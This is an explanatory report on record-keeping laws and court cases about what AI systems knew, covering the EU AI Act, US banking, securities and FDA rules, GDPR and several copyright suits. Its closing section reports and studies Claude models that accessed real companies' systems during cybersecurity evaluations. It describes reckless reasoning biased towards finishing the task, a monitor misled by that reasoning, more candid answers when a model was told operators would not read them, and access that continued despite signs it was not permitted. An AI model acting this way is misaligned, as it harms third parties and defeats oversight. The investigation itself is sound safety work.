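A bank can choose to keep a dated document store and a log of every retrieval, but a regulator can count on finding them only if the law requires them. The laws on regulated deployments require records of training data, events, changes or reasons, but rarely of what an AI system knew. Several of these laws don't cover the loan case.

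### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest record-keeping duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including credit assessment and recruitment. AI that serves as a safety component in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, can also be high-risk. The credit entry in Annex III covers only assessments of people, not companies. The assistant in the loan case assessed a company, so these duties would not cover its recommendation, but they probably would if the applicant were a sole trader.

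The duties have also not started yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July 2026, a few days before the first were due to apply. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the amended text, gives the new dates:

- Annex III uses: 2 December 2027, moved from 2 August 2026
- AI in Annex I products: 2 August 2028, moved from 2 August 2027

The legislators explained that the burden was heavier than expected because the technical standards and the national bodies that check compliance were late. The National Law Review cautions companies against treating the change as a general pause, because other parts of the Act already apply.

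Once the duties start, Article 10 will require a provider (the company that develops a system or markets it under its own name) to manage the data used to train and test the system. The provider must consider how it collected the data, where the data came from, how staff labelled and cleaned it, and whether it has gaps or biases. The 2026 amendments kept this duty, but for a system that involves no training it covers only the test data. A document store that the assistant searches is neither training data nor test data, so Article 10 would not cover the false filing if the bank had only added it to the store. Article 26 requires a deployer (the organisation using the system) to ensure that input data under its control is relevant and sufficiently representative. It does not require the deployer to record when each document arrived.

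Article 11 requires technical documentation before the system goes on the market, and the provider must keep it for ten years afterwards. It must describe the training data's provenance and main characteristics, how the provider obtained and selected the data, and the changes made to the system over its life. Small and medium-sized companies, and now somewhat larger ones, may use a simplified form. The documentation could show that a fine-tuning dataset included register filings from March 2026, but the Act does not require a list of individual documents.

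Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications and help monitor the system in use. The Act lists specific contents only for systems that identify people remotely from faces or other biometric data. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The Act has no such list for credit assessment, so a provider could log the time, the model version and the recommendation, leave out the retrieved passages, and argue that it complied.

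Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Banks keep them as part of the records that financial services law requires. If six months were the only minimum that applied, a bank could delete the log of a 10 March decision on 10 September. An investigator who asked in June would find the log, but legal cases can take much longer. The judgment on the Companies House error of 2009 came almost six years after the error.

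### The public summary of training data

A general-purpose model can perform many different tasks. The language model inside the bank's assistant is an example. Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 of the Act has required the developer of a newly marketed general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content. Developers of models already on the market by that date have until 2 August 2027. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets what it calls a common minimal baseline. Developers use the template to report broad size ranges, kinds of source, the period of any web crawling and the latest date on which they acquired data.

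The deadlines for these summaries did not move in 2026, and the Commission can now enforce them. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission's first use of its powers covered copyright as well as safety and cybersecurity.

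OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) follows the template and gives two end dates for data collection. OpenAI's crawler collected web data from about March 2013 to May 2026. In the field for the latest acquisition date, OpenAI writes that the datasets come from different periods, "with some data collected no later than 6 August 2026". OpenAI states a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026, and the model's financial knowledge ends in June when measured with the FinCutBench questions. All four end dates can be right because they refer to different things.

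The summary would not show whether the model was trained on the false filing. The crawl covered March 2026, and OpenAI lists "legal and government resources" among the main kinds of site it crawled, so the filing could have been in the data. But the summary names no sites, although the template asks for the most relevant domain names. OpenAI also discloses that it trained the model on text written by GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and on data from its other products, so a fact from March could have reached the model through those sources too.

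DeepSeek's (2026) technical documentation for its V4 models doesn't follow the template and is much less precise. It describes the pretraining data as public information from the internet and licensed datasets from other companies. For later training, DeepSeek used question-and-answer pairs produced by its research team, a small portion of them potentially based on user input. The document gives no collection period or latest acquisition date for any of this data. Its only dates concern the models and the document itself. DeepSeek lists the document as published on 27 April 2026 but updated on 24 April, so one of those dates looks wrong. An investigator could infer that the original weights contain nothing from after their release on 24 April, but could not tell whether the data ended in March 2026 or a year earlier.

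DeepSeek's disclosures for an older model, V3, were more detailed but left similar gaps. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* notes that the company's account of the V3 data does not separate pages DeepSeek crawled itself from existing public datasets. This affects dates because existing datasets often contain old copies of pages. DeepSeek also acknowledged that some pages in the data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned facts from those models.

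These two documents are fairly typical of large developers. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents a method for scoring the summaries, and the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* publishes the grades. The lab has found 80 summaries and graded 64. GPT-6 Astra has a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and DeepSeek-V4 has a D+ for both. The best grades went to small developers with open models, such as Pleias in France, so a better summary is feasible for some models. The lab also lists 46 models that appear to need a summary but for which it could not find one. One is GPT-5.6 Sol, whose knowledge ran past its stated cutoff in the FinCutBench tests.

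Maynard points out in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that nobody maintains an official register of the summaries and no outside auditor checks them. A developer ticks the same box whether licensed data made up most of the training text or a tiny part of it. California's training-data law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires more detail about dates, but only for whole datasets. Developers must state the period in which they collected the data, whether collection is continuing, and when they first used the datasets.

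Orr (2026) objects in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that such laws do not reveal the practices, standards and reasoning behind a dataset. A confidential, searchable list of documents would be more useful than even those details for answering the regulator's question. The AI Act moves toward this by requiring most developers to prepare fuller documentation, including where the data came from and how they selected it, and to give it to the AI Office on request. Developers of open models are exempt unless a model poses systemic risk, but they must still publish the summary.

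### Banking and securities

For fifteen years, US banks followed guidance known as SR 11-7, which asked them to document each model well enough for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it works. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced that guidance. One of the three agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), says in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that generative and agentic AI models "are not within the scope of this guidance" because they are novel and changing quickly. The new guidance covers complex quantitative methods that turn data into numerical estimates. In the loan case, it would cover a conventional credit-scoring model but not the assistant that read the score and the filing and wrote the recommendation.

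Even for models within its scope, the new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the OCC states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to a footnote quoted in *SR 26-2 lands*, a blog post by the software vendor Roval AI, a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for tools outside the guidance. The agencies also announced plans to ask for information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

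Older credit law comes closer to the regulator's question, and it applies whatever technology a lender uses. US Regulation B entitles a rejected applicant, including a company, to the main reasons for the refusal. Its official commentary requires the reasons to describe the "factors actually considered or scored". A US bank's notice to the firm would be wrong if it gave weak cash flow as the reason when the assistant had relied on the filing.

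Regulation B also requires the lender to keep the recorded information it used to evaluate an application for 25 months for consumers and generally 12 months for businesses. For a business with annual revenue above $1 million, the period is 60 days after the lender gives notice of its decision, unless the business asks for the reasons or for the records to be kept. A bank that notified such a firm on 10 March could discard the file after 9 May, before the regulator asked its question in June.

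Securities firms have stricter record-keeping rules. Under Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a broker-dealer, which trades securities for customers or itself, must keep business communications for at least three years. It can store electronic records in a form that nobody can rewrite or erase. Since 2023 it can instead use a system that logs every change and deletion, with the time and, where applicable, the person responsible, so that the original can be recreated. If a broker's AI assistant had sent a customer advice on 10 March, an examiner could recover the message in 2028 even if an employee had since edited it. The rule does not mention prompts or retrieved passages. Unless these count as business communications or the firm keeps them for another reason, the examiner could establish what the assistant told the customer but not what information it had.

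Canada's Guideline E-23 is broader than the US bank guidance. It was issued by the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, takes effect on 1 May 2027, and applies to banks, insurers and other federally regulated institutions. Its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine learning. Institutions will have to keep an inventory of their models and document their data, development, review, deployment and monitoring, in proportion to the risk. These records would help a regulator identify the model behind a recommendation and the changes made to it. The guideline does not require a log of what the model read for each answer.

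### Medicines and medical devices

Medicine manufacturers have had to keep histories of changes to electronic records for much longer. Part 11 of the US Food and Drug Administration's rules, in force since 1997, requires "secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails". These log when an operator creates, changes or deletes a record, and a change must not hide the earlier entry. Suppose an AI system at a vaccine factory recommended rejecting a batch at 14:00, and an employee corrected the batch's recorded storage temperature from 9 to 7 degrees at 14:05. The audit trail would show that the recorded temperature was still 9 degrees at 14:00, but not whether the system had read that record, because the rule covers operators' changes rather than everything a program retrieves.

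The equivalent EU guidance on computerised systems is Annex 11 of the rules on good manufacturing practice (GMP). In July 2025 the European Commission published a draft Annex 22, which covers AI, and took comments until 7 October. The draft has no legal force, so inspectors rely on Annex 11 and the general GMP rules until a final version takes effect.

The draft covers only models that stay fixed after training and always give the same output for the same input. An inspector can rerun such a model on the stored input and should get the original result, which avoids much of the difficulty of reconstructing an answer. The draft excludes generative AI, including language models, from critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. When generative AI is used for other purposes, the draft expects qualified staff to check that the output is suitable.

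The draft also requires manufacturers to keep test data separate from training data and to record who has had access to the test data. This is meant to stop a model from scoring well because it was trained on the answers. A manufacturer that trains its own model can meet this requirement with ordinary access records. One that buys a pretrained model depends on the supplier's records, because statistical tests cannot reliably rule out that a single document was in the training data.

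In the United States, a medical device manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve changes to an AI model in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan. The plan contains the planned modifications, the procedure for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of software that looks for tumours in scans might plan to retrain the model on images from new scanners and release the update only if the retrained model misses no more tumours than the current one. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release updates that follow it without a new application, but a change outside the plan may need one.

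The EU AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn. A change the provider described in the original documentation does not count as a substantial modification, so it does not require a new assessment. The provision will apply to AI in medical devices from August 2028.

Under both schemes, the regulator knows which changes the manufacturer may make, but needs the manufacturer's records to find out which version analyzed a particular patient's scan. Because two hospitals may install the same update weeks apart, each scan needs a log entry with the model version.

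### Keeping a full record while erasing personal data

A more complete record is more likely to contain information about people. In the loan case, the filing would name the firm's directors, and the log might include the loan officer's messages. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organisations must not keep personal data longer than they need it, and they must correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. People can also ask an organisation to erase data about them. The GDPR protects only people, so a director could make such a request but the firm could not.

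Despite the right to erasure, an organisation can keep data that it needs to meet a legal obligation under EU or national law, or to establish or defend a legal claim. Once the AI Act's log duty applies, a company could refuse to erase a required log for the first six months, but after that it would need another reason. The right to erasure therefore conflicts most with records that a company keeps voluntarily in case someone asks about a decision years later.

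If the bank corrected its records by deleting the false statement that a director's firm was insolvent, it would also delete the evidence that explained the refusal. A bitemporal store can instead label the statement as false and keep an accurate record that the bank held it from 5 to 15 March. The GDPR also lets people ask for data to be restricted rather than erased in some situations, such as when they need it for a legal claim. The bank would then keep the data but stop using it for most other purposes.

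Destroying an encryption key can remove personal data from a log that nobody can edit. The software encrypts each person's entries with that person's own random key before adding them to the log, and the chained hashes cover the encrypted text. When the bank has to erase one director's data, it destroys that director's key. The entries become unreadable, but their hashes still match, so an auditor can verify that nobody has altered the rest of the log.

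Destroying the key erases a record only if every copy was encrypted with that key. A readable copy may survive in the search index, an agent's summary or a supplier's log, and a backup of the key may survive too. Destroying the key is also only a partial legal remedy, because the European data protection authorities, in their 2025 draft guidelines on blockchains, still treat encrypted personal data as personal data. It also destroys the auditor's evidence, since the log would show that an entry existed on 10 March but not what it contained.

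Another option is to delete the text and keep only its hash, against which the bank can check any copy that the director or a court later produces. A plain hash offers little protection when there are few possible values, however. There are about 36,500 possible dates of birth in a century, and a computer can hash them all in well under a second to find the one that matches. The usual remedy is to add a long random number, called a salt:

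stored value = H(salt, record)

Without the salt, nobody can test guesses against the stored value. If the bank gave the director the salt and a copy of the record before deleting its own, the director could later prove what the record contained. If every copy of either were lost, nobody could use the hash to prove this.

None of these methods removes information that a model has learned, because deleting text or destroying a key does not change the weights.

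### How far the evidence meets the legal demands

The marks in this table apply to records that are complete and genuine. "Dated questions and statistical tests" includes membership tests and checks on unlearning.

| Legal demand | Training records | Store history and answer log | Dated questions and statistical tests | Reruns with evidence changed | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin and preparation of training data (AI Act, high-risk) | Met | Not met | Partly met | Not met | Not met |
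| Latest date of training data (AI Act, public summary) | Met | Not met | Partly met | Not met | Not met |
| Events during use (AI Act, high-risk) | Not met | Met | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Every change to a record, with the original recoverable (SEC and FDA) | Not met | Met | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Factors actually considered in refusing credit (Regulation B) | Not met | Partly met | Not met | Partly met | Not met |
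| Device version in use on a given day (FDA) | Partly met | Met | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Erasure of personal data (GDPR) | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Not met | Not met |

Good records meet most of the requirements about origin, events and changes. Tests can only partly replace missing training records, because they do not show when a developer collected the training data.

The demand for actual reasons is the hardest to meet. A log does not show which passages mattered, reruns give only a probability for any one decision, and written reasoning can omit real factors or include irrelevant ones.

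No single kind of evidence can fully show that data has been erased. Training records show which documents to remove, and operators can delete the copies in a data store. Tests may reveal that a model still recalls the data, but failure to recall it does not prove that the data is gone.

### Secrecy, cost and the case for lighter duties

Suppliers object that training records would reveal trade secrets and security weaknesses. To address this, the AI Act limits who can examine them. Authorities may have full access to the training data of high-risk systems but must keep it confidential. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach in a 2025 ruling on automated credit scoring. If a company cites trade secrecy when a person asks for an explanation, it must give the disputed information to the court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interest against the person's.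 A supplier can also publish only a hash of its document list and show the list itself to an authority.

A bank may have less access than the authorities. The EU AI Act requires a supplier of a model used in a high-risk system to agree in writing what information and technical access it will give the system's provider. It does not list specific records, so a supplier could argue that the provider does not need its checkpoints or training order. If a bank turns a general product into a high-risk system, the original provider normally has to hand over documentation, unless it has clearly specified that the product must not be changed in this way. A bank that will need these records later should secure them in the contract.

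Storage costs depend greatly on what the bank keeps. A context of 20,000 tokens is about 80 kilobytes of English text, so a million answers a year would take up about 80 gigabytes, or 480 gigabytes over six years, which fits on one ordinary disk. Storing the model's internal activity for the same million answers would take about 5.2 petabytes, or 65,000 times as much, if the model has 32 layers and produces 4,096 two-byte numbers per layer for each token. The bank need not store this activity if it keeps the weights and the text, because it can run the model again. If it uses a supplier's model that it can't copy, it would have neither the internal activity nor the weights needed to reproduce it.

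The larger costs are securing the logs, controlling who reads them and finding staff to review them. A complete log also puts customers at risk, since a thief could take years of their financial details. Keeping records of routine questions for less time than records of refusals would reduce that risk. So would storing each retrieved document once and logging only its version and the passages used.

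The case for lighter duties rests partly on experience with SR 11-7. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) describes substantial spending on periodic validation and documentation, and reports that supervisors and banks had applied the guidance more prescriptively than intended, especially at community banks. A small lender could spend heavily on reports that nobody used. The agencies also argue that generative AI is changing too quickly for fixed rules.

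American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that these tools still need governance even though the guidance leaves them out. The speed of change is a good reason not to prescribe a particular test or explanation method, since many current ones may soon be obsolete. It is a weaker reason not to require a log of the text a model received, because that log would be just as useful with a different model. A bank also can't recreate a retrieval log it never kept, although it can write a missing validation report later.

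Because the EU delayed the AI Act's logging duty until December 2027, a lender that uses AI to refuse a person credit in December 2026 does not have to keep the log that the Act will require. The duty will not cover earlier decisions when it starts, so if the person complains in 2028, the investigator will have to rely on whatever records the lender kept under other laws or by choice.

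## Court cases and investigations that turned on what a system knew

Courts and agencies have settled disputes over automated systems using whatever evidence the parties had kept. They usually decide a narrower question than what the system knew, and a document that is central under one legal test can be irrelevant under another.

### Whose knowledge counts when a program makes the contract

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) concerns 13 cryptocurrency trades that two computer programs made without human involvement. Quoine ran the exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with software that one of B2C2's directors, Maxime Boonen, had written almost entirely by himself.

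The software normally calculated its prices from the exchange's list of open orders. Boonen had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether in case the list was empty. The market rate at the time of the trades was about 0.04. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed most of the orders on the exchange. The list shrank, and on 19 April the exchange's software flagged two customers as possibly unable to repay ether they had borrowed. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's fallback price. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

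Quoine argued that the contracts failed because the customers had made a mistake. Under Singapore's common law, this defence requires that the other party actually knew of the mistake. Under equity, a more flexible body of rules, it is enough that a reasonable person would have known of it and that the other party acted unconscionably. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the court had to decide whose knowledge to examine and at what time.

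Quoine asked the court to imagine that the parties had met on a trading floor just before the trades. The four judges in the majority called this "wholly artificial", because both sides had chosen to let programs make their contracts. They stressed that B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input and did only what Boonen had programmed it to do. They therefore traced the output back to Boonen and asked whether he had set the fallback price knowing that only someone making a mistake would ever accept it, and intending to profit from that. The relevant period ran from the programming until the trades, so a person who discovered a mistake in between and left the program running could not escape responsibility.

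The evidence was mainly Boonen's testimony and the history of the design. He had reduced the fallback price from a very high number to 50 bitcoin and then to 10, and he explained that the software could not run without a price. The trial judge accepted that Boonen thought a trade at that price unlikely and had not considered in detail how one might happen. The majority saw no reason to overturn this finding and ruled for B2C2 on the contract. They also held that the customers' mistake was about whether the exchange would work properly, not about a term of the contract, so the common-law defence would have failed whatever Boonen knew. The ruling is final because the Court of Appeal is Singapore's highest court.

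On the morning after the trades, Boonen sent Quoine an email with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". The majority gave it little weight because it showed what he thought after the trades, outside the relevant period. The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, considered it the key document. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have concluded from the circumstances, and the email showed that Boonen recognised the error as soon as he saw the trades.

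The majority's reasoning is hard to apply to a trained model. A language model with fixed weights and no randomness could come close to always giving the same output for the same input, but it would not be doing only what a programmer had told it to do. Boonen chose the figure of 10 bitcoin and could explain why, whereas nobody at the bank or its supplier chose to refuse the loan of 10 March. The refusal came from weights that training had adjusted and from a filing that software had added to the store five days earlier. Tracing it back to a programmer might lead to someone who had never heard of the firm. The trial judge had expected such difficulties and wrote that the law would have to develop, particularly for AI that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

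The majority's rule about time is easier to apply. If a bank employee learned on 8 March that the filing was false and left the assistant running, a court could take the employee's knowledge into account, even though the correction was not yet in the store. Mance's test requires a record of the circumstances, though not a programmer. The log of 10 March could show which documents a reasonable lender would have been judging. That lender would probably have believed an official register, so the bank might do well under this test too.

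### An AI agent that did not mention a rule

A company might also try to excuse its ignorance of something by saying that its AI system's output didn't mention it. The FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026) is a warning letter, dated 2 April, to a drug manufacturer in Livonia, Michigan, that the agency had inspected in October 2025. According to the trade magazine Manufacturing Chemist, the letter has a separate section on "Inappropriate Use of Artificial Intelligence in Pharmaceutical Manufacturing".

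The company told inspectors that it had used AI agents to create drug specifications, procedures and production records that would meet FDA requirements. *Use of AI Agents leads to the first FDA Warning Letter* reports that the company had apparently used these documents without further review. It had also distributed products without process validation, which is evidence that a manufacturing process reliably gives a product of the required quality. According to IntuitionLabs' *FDA First AI cGMP Warning Letter*, the company said the AI agent had never told staff that validation was required.

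The FDA expects a company that uses AI to draft such documents to review them, so it could find a violation without establishing what the agent knew. The requirement is in published federal rules, so it was very probably in the training data of the model behind the agent. Establishing whether the agent could have stated the rule, and whether anyone asked, would require a log of the conversations. The answers might matter in a dispute between the company and its software supplier, but the company, as the manufacturer, would still have a duty to know the rules. A US bank would be in a similar position if it failed to tell a rejected applicant why because its assistant had not mentioned Regulation B.

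NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) counts the letter as the FDA's fourth to mention AI, although several reports call it the first about AI. Manufacturing Chemist says more narrowly that it is believed to be the first to name AI misuse as a deficiency in drug manufacturing, which is compatible with NutraIngredients' count. The company has since stopped making drugs.

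### Whether trained weights contain what they learned from

In November 2025, courts in Munich and London ruled a week apart on whether a model's weights contain copies of the works used to train it. They reached opposite conclusions, but on different evidence.

The Munich case concerned the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, argued that OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorised the lyrics and could reproduce them almost word for word. The court agreed. Meese (2025) reports in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* that the court held the lyrics were copied twice under copyright law, once in the model and again when the model delivered them to a user. The court also held that the exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works to analyse them, did not cover training the model.

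The main evidence was that simple prompts brought the lyrics out. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* also quotes a passage on the probabilities of the tokens in the memorised text, which were "often close to 100%". Such figures are strong evidence because the probabilities multiply. If a model gives each token of a 100-token verse a probability of 0.99, it will write the whole verse correctly with a probability of

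0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

An average of 0.5 per token would still be good prediction for unfamiliar text, but the result would be less than 1 in 10³⁰. Extraction of this kind shows that the model was trained on the lyrics, but not when or from which website.

In the London case, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, an image-generating model. Getty dropped its claim about training because there was no evidence that the training took place in the UK. It also dropped its claim about the model's outputs after Stability blocked the relevant prompts, according to SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case*. The main remaining copyright question was whether the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country.

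The judge held that it was not. In a passage quoted by the law firm Wiggin (2025), the judge accepted that exposure to the works alters the weights during training, but found that the finished model "does not store any of those Copyright Works" and that its weights were purely the product of patterns and features learned in training. The court did find limited trademark infringement, because Getty's watermarks had appeared in some outputs. Those watermarks are good evidence that the model was trained on Getty's images, but not that any particular photograph can be recovered from it.

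The two rulings' findings of fact are compatible, because a model can memorise a few famous texts without keeping a recoverable copy of most of the works it was trained on. The Munich court had nine specific texts and outputs that matched them, while the London court had to judge the model as a whole after Getty dropped its claim about outputs.

The legal disagreement is over what counts as containing a work. One argument for the Munich view is that a compressed file, like a model, holds no readable text, yet it is a copy because a computer can recover the text from it. One argument against it is that a compressed file is made to keep one text and returns that text every time, whereas a model is not trained for that purpose and returns a memorised text only in response to some prompts. Wyczik's *Lost in (incidental) memorization* makes a related objection that the Munich ruling stretches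 the meaning of reproduction by treating incidental memorisation as infringement.

Neither ruling is final. In September 2026, Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* listed an appeal as pending before Munich's higher court, and the firm's *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* listed one as pending in London in May.

Even final rulings would be of limited use to the regulator in the loan case, because copyright protects the wording of a text and not the facts in it. A model that could output the fact that the firm was insolvent, but could not reproduce the filing, would contain no copy of the filing under either court's approach. The Munich court's kind of evidence is still more useful than the other court's, because prompting a model can show that it can output a particular fact, which a general account of how weights store patterns cannot show.

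### Chat logs as evidence, and their cost in privacy

The *New York Times* and other newspapers are suing OpenAI for training its models on their articles and for outputs that, they allege, reproduce those articles. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. In a later order, which Thurrott's *OpenAI Must Turn Over ChatGPT Logs in New York Times Case* quotes, Wang referred to "potential spoliation concerns", where spoliation means the loss of evidence. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the duty to preserve the logs in June, despite OpenAI's objection that it harmed users' privacy, Law360 reports.

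In November Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. They are a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 that excludes conversations from business customers and developers who use the programming interface, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). OpenAI formally objected on 24 November. It had offered to search the sample for conversations involving the newspapers and produce only those. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Stein later affirmed Wang's orders and rejected both that proposal and the privacy objection.

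Ordinary users' conversations can show how often readers get newspaper articles from a model, which the newspapers' own tests cannot. If a newspaper prompts a model until it reproduces an article, the result shows only that the model can do so. The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* reports that Wang considered the logs relevant both to the alleged infringement and to OpenAI's claim that the *Times* manipulated evidence.

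OpenAI argued that 99.99 per cent of the conversations have nothing to do with the newspapers' content, according to Analytics Insight's *Judge Orders OpenAI to Hand Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*. The remaining 0.01 per cent of the 20 million would be about 2,000 conversations. Because the sample is random, that would be enough to estimate the overall rate to within about 4 per cent of its value. At that rate, every billion similar conversations would include about 100,000 related to the newspapers' content, and OpenAI stores tens of billions of logs. A search would produce fewer irrelevant conversations, but it could miss an answer that reproduced part of an article without naming the newspaper.

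In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before the company introduced a filter to block the reproduction of protected books and articles. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that Wang put off deciding whether to penalise OpenAI. A filter can change what users receive without changing the model's weights, so logs from after its introduction could make a model appear to have memorised less than it had.

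Without the text of any web pages that ChatGPT fetched, the logs cannot show whether a reproduced paragraph came from the model's weights or from one of those pages. They also cannot show when OpenAI collected the article for training.

The privacy risk falls on millions of people who have no part in the lawsuit. The preservation order covered conversations that OpenAI would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had asked it to delete. To protect these people, the court relied on the removal of identifying details, an existing order that restricts how the parties use the material, and rules that restrict much of it to the lawyers. These measures reduce the risk, but a person who describes an illness, an employer and a home town in one conversation may be identifiable without a name. A bank that keeps full logs for its regulator should expect that someone else may demand them in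 a lawsuit.

### Whether Claude models had reason to think their targets were real

In four incidents, Claude models gained access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models' instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The investigators had complete transcripts, written reasoning, the weights, and the ability to rerun the models from any point, which is nearly everything an outside examiner usually lacks. They still could not fully establish what the models had taken to be real.

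In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed the first three incidents. The company concluded that the models had apparently believed their targets were part of a simulation, because their reasoning regularly described the internet as simulated. Anthropic withdrew that conclusion in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models said.

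For the September assessment, the investigators first tested whether Claude Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence it had during the incident. They showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the incident on its own and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79 per cent of the outputs to be real. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly identified the evidence as real in only three of its actions, or 1 per cent. For an internal research model involved in another incident, the figures were 66 and 31 per cent for the period when it was considering the question.

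This comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. The investigators asked the copies directly, while the original model did not have to address the question, and Mythos 5 did not do so for 27 per cent of its actions. The copies also judged each output without the earlier context, which included the false statement that there was no internet access. But the test still shows that the evidence was recognisable.

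The investigators then paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after committing to a harmful plan, it acknowledged this possibility in up to 88 per cent of answers. Much later in the transcript, the figure was close to zero, although there was more evidence by then that the systems were real. The share of answers acknowledging possible harm rose from 13 to 27 per cent when the investigators described the reply as a private note that the operators would not read.

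Rerunning Mythos 5 with edited evidence tested whether its statements affected its behaviour. At one decision point, when there were stronger signs that the target was a real system, the model wrote that it might be real in about 88 per cent of runs, up from about 11 per cent. The share of runs in which it went ahead stayed at about 45 per cent. Only an unambiguous statement that it was on the live internet stopped the model from continuing by the original route, and in 22 per cent of those runs it looked for a simulated alternative.

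The same method gave a different explanation for Claude Opus 4.7. Its reasoning had called the target real, and it said in 75 per cent of answers that it was authorised to access the system. The investigators varied the evidence on each point separately:

| Change to the transcript | Runs in which Opus 4.7 accessed the real system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
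| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

The model's behaviour depended heavily on evidence about permission and hardly at all on evidence that the company was real. Investigators who checked only whether the model knew its target was real would have missed the effect of permission.

Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text gave weaker evidence. Mythos 5's reasoning for 234 actions described the environment as simulated, but the translations for 44 of those actions contained signs that the environment was real. Anthropic does not treat this as decisive, because the translations can contain false statements.

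Written reasoning can also mislead an examiner. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged about half of Mythos 5's actions when it couldn't read the model's reasoning, but only about 1 per cent when it could, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the targets were simulated.

Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing the task and that their actions were reckless. It found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware that it was being misleading. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief and how much weight to give a model's account of its own reasoning. The company was also investigating its own models, and it often used other AI models to grade the results. It has agreed to give METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, access to the transcripts and to staff for a separate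 investigation.

A court might be able to decide a case without deciding what a model believed. Under the equitable test in *Quoine*, the court considers what a reasonable person would have known. An examiner can apply a similar standard to a transcript by asking whether a careful person with the same information would have stopped to check. Given the information Mythos 5 had, a careful person fairly clearly would have. The court would still have to decide which people or companies should be held responsible for the failure.
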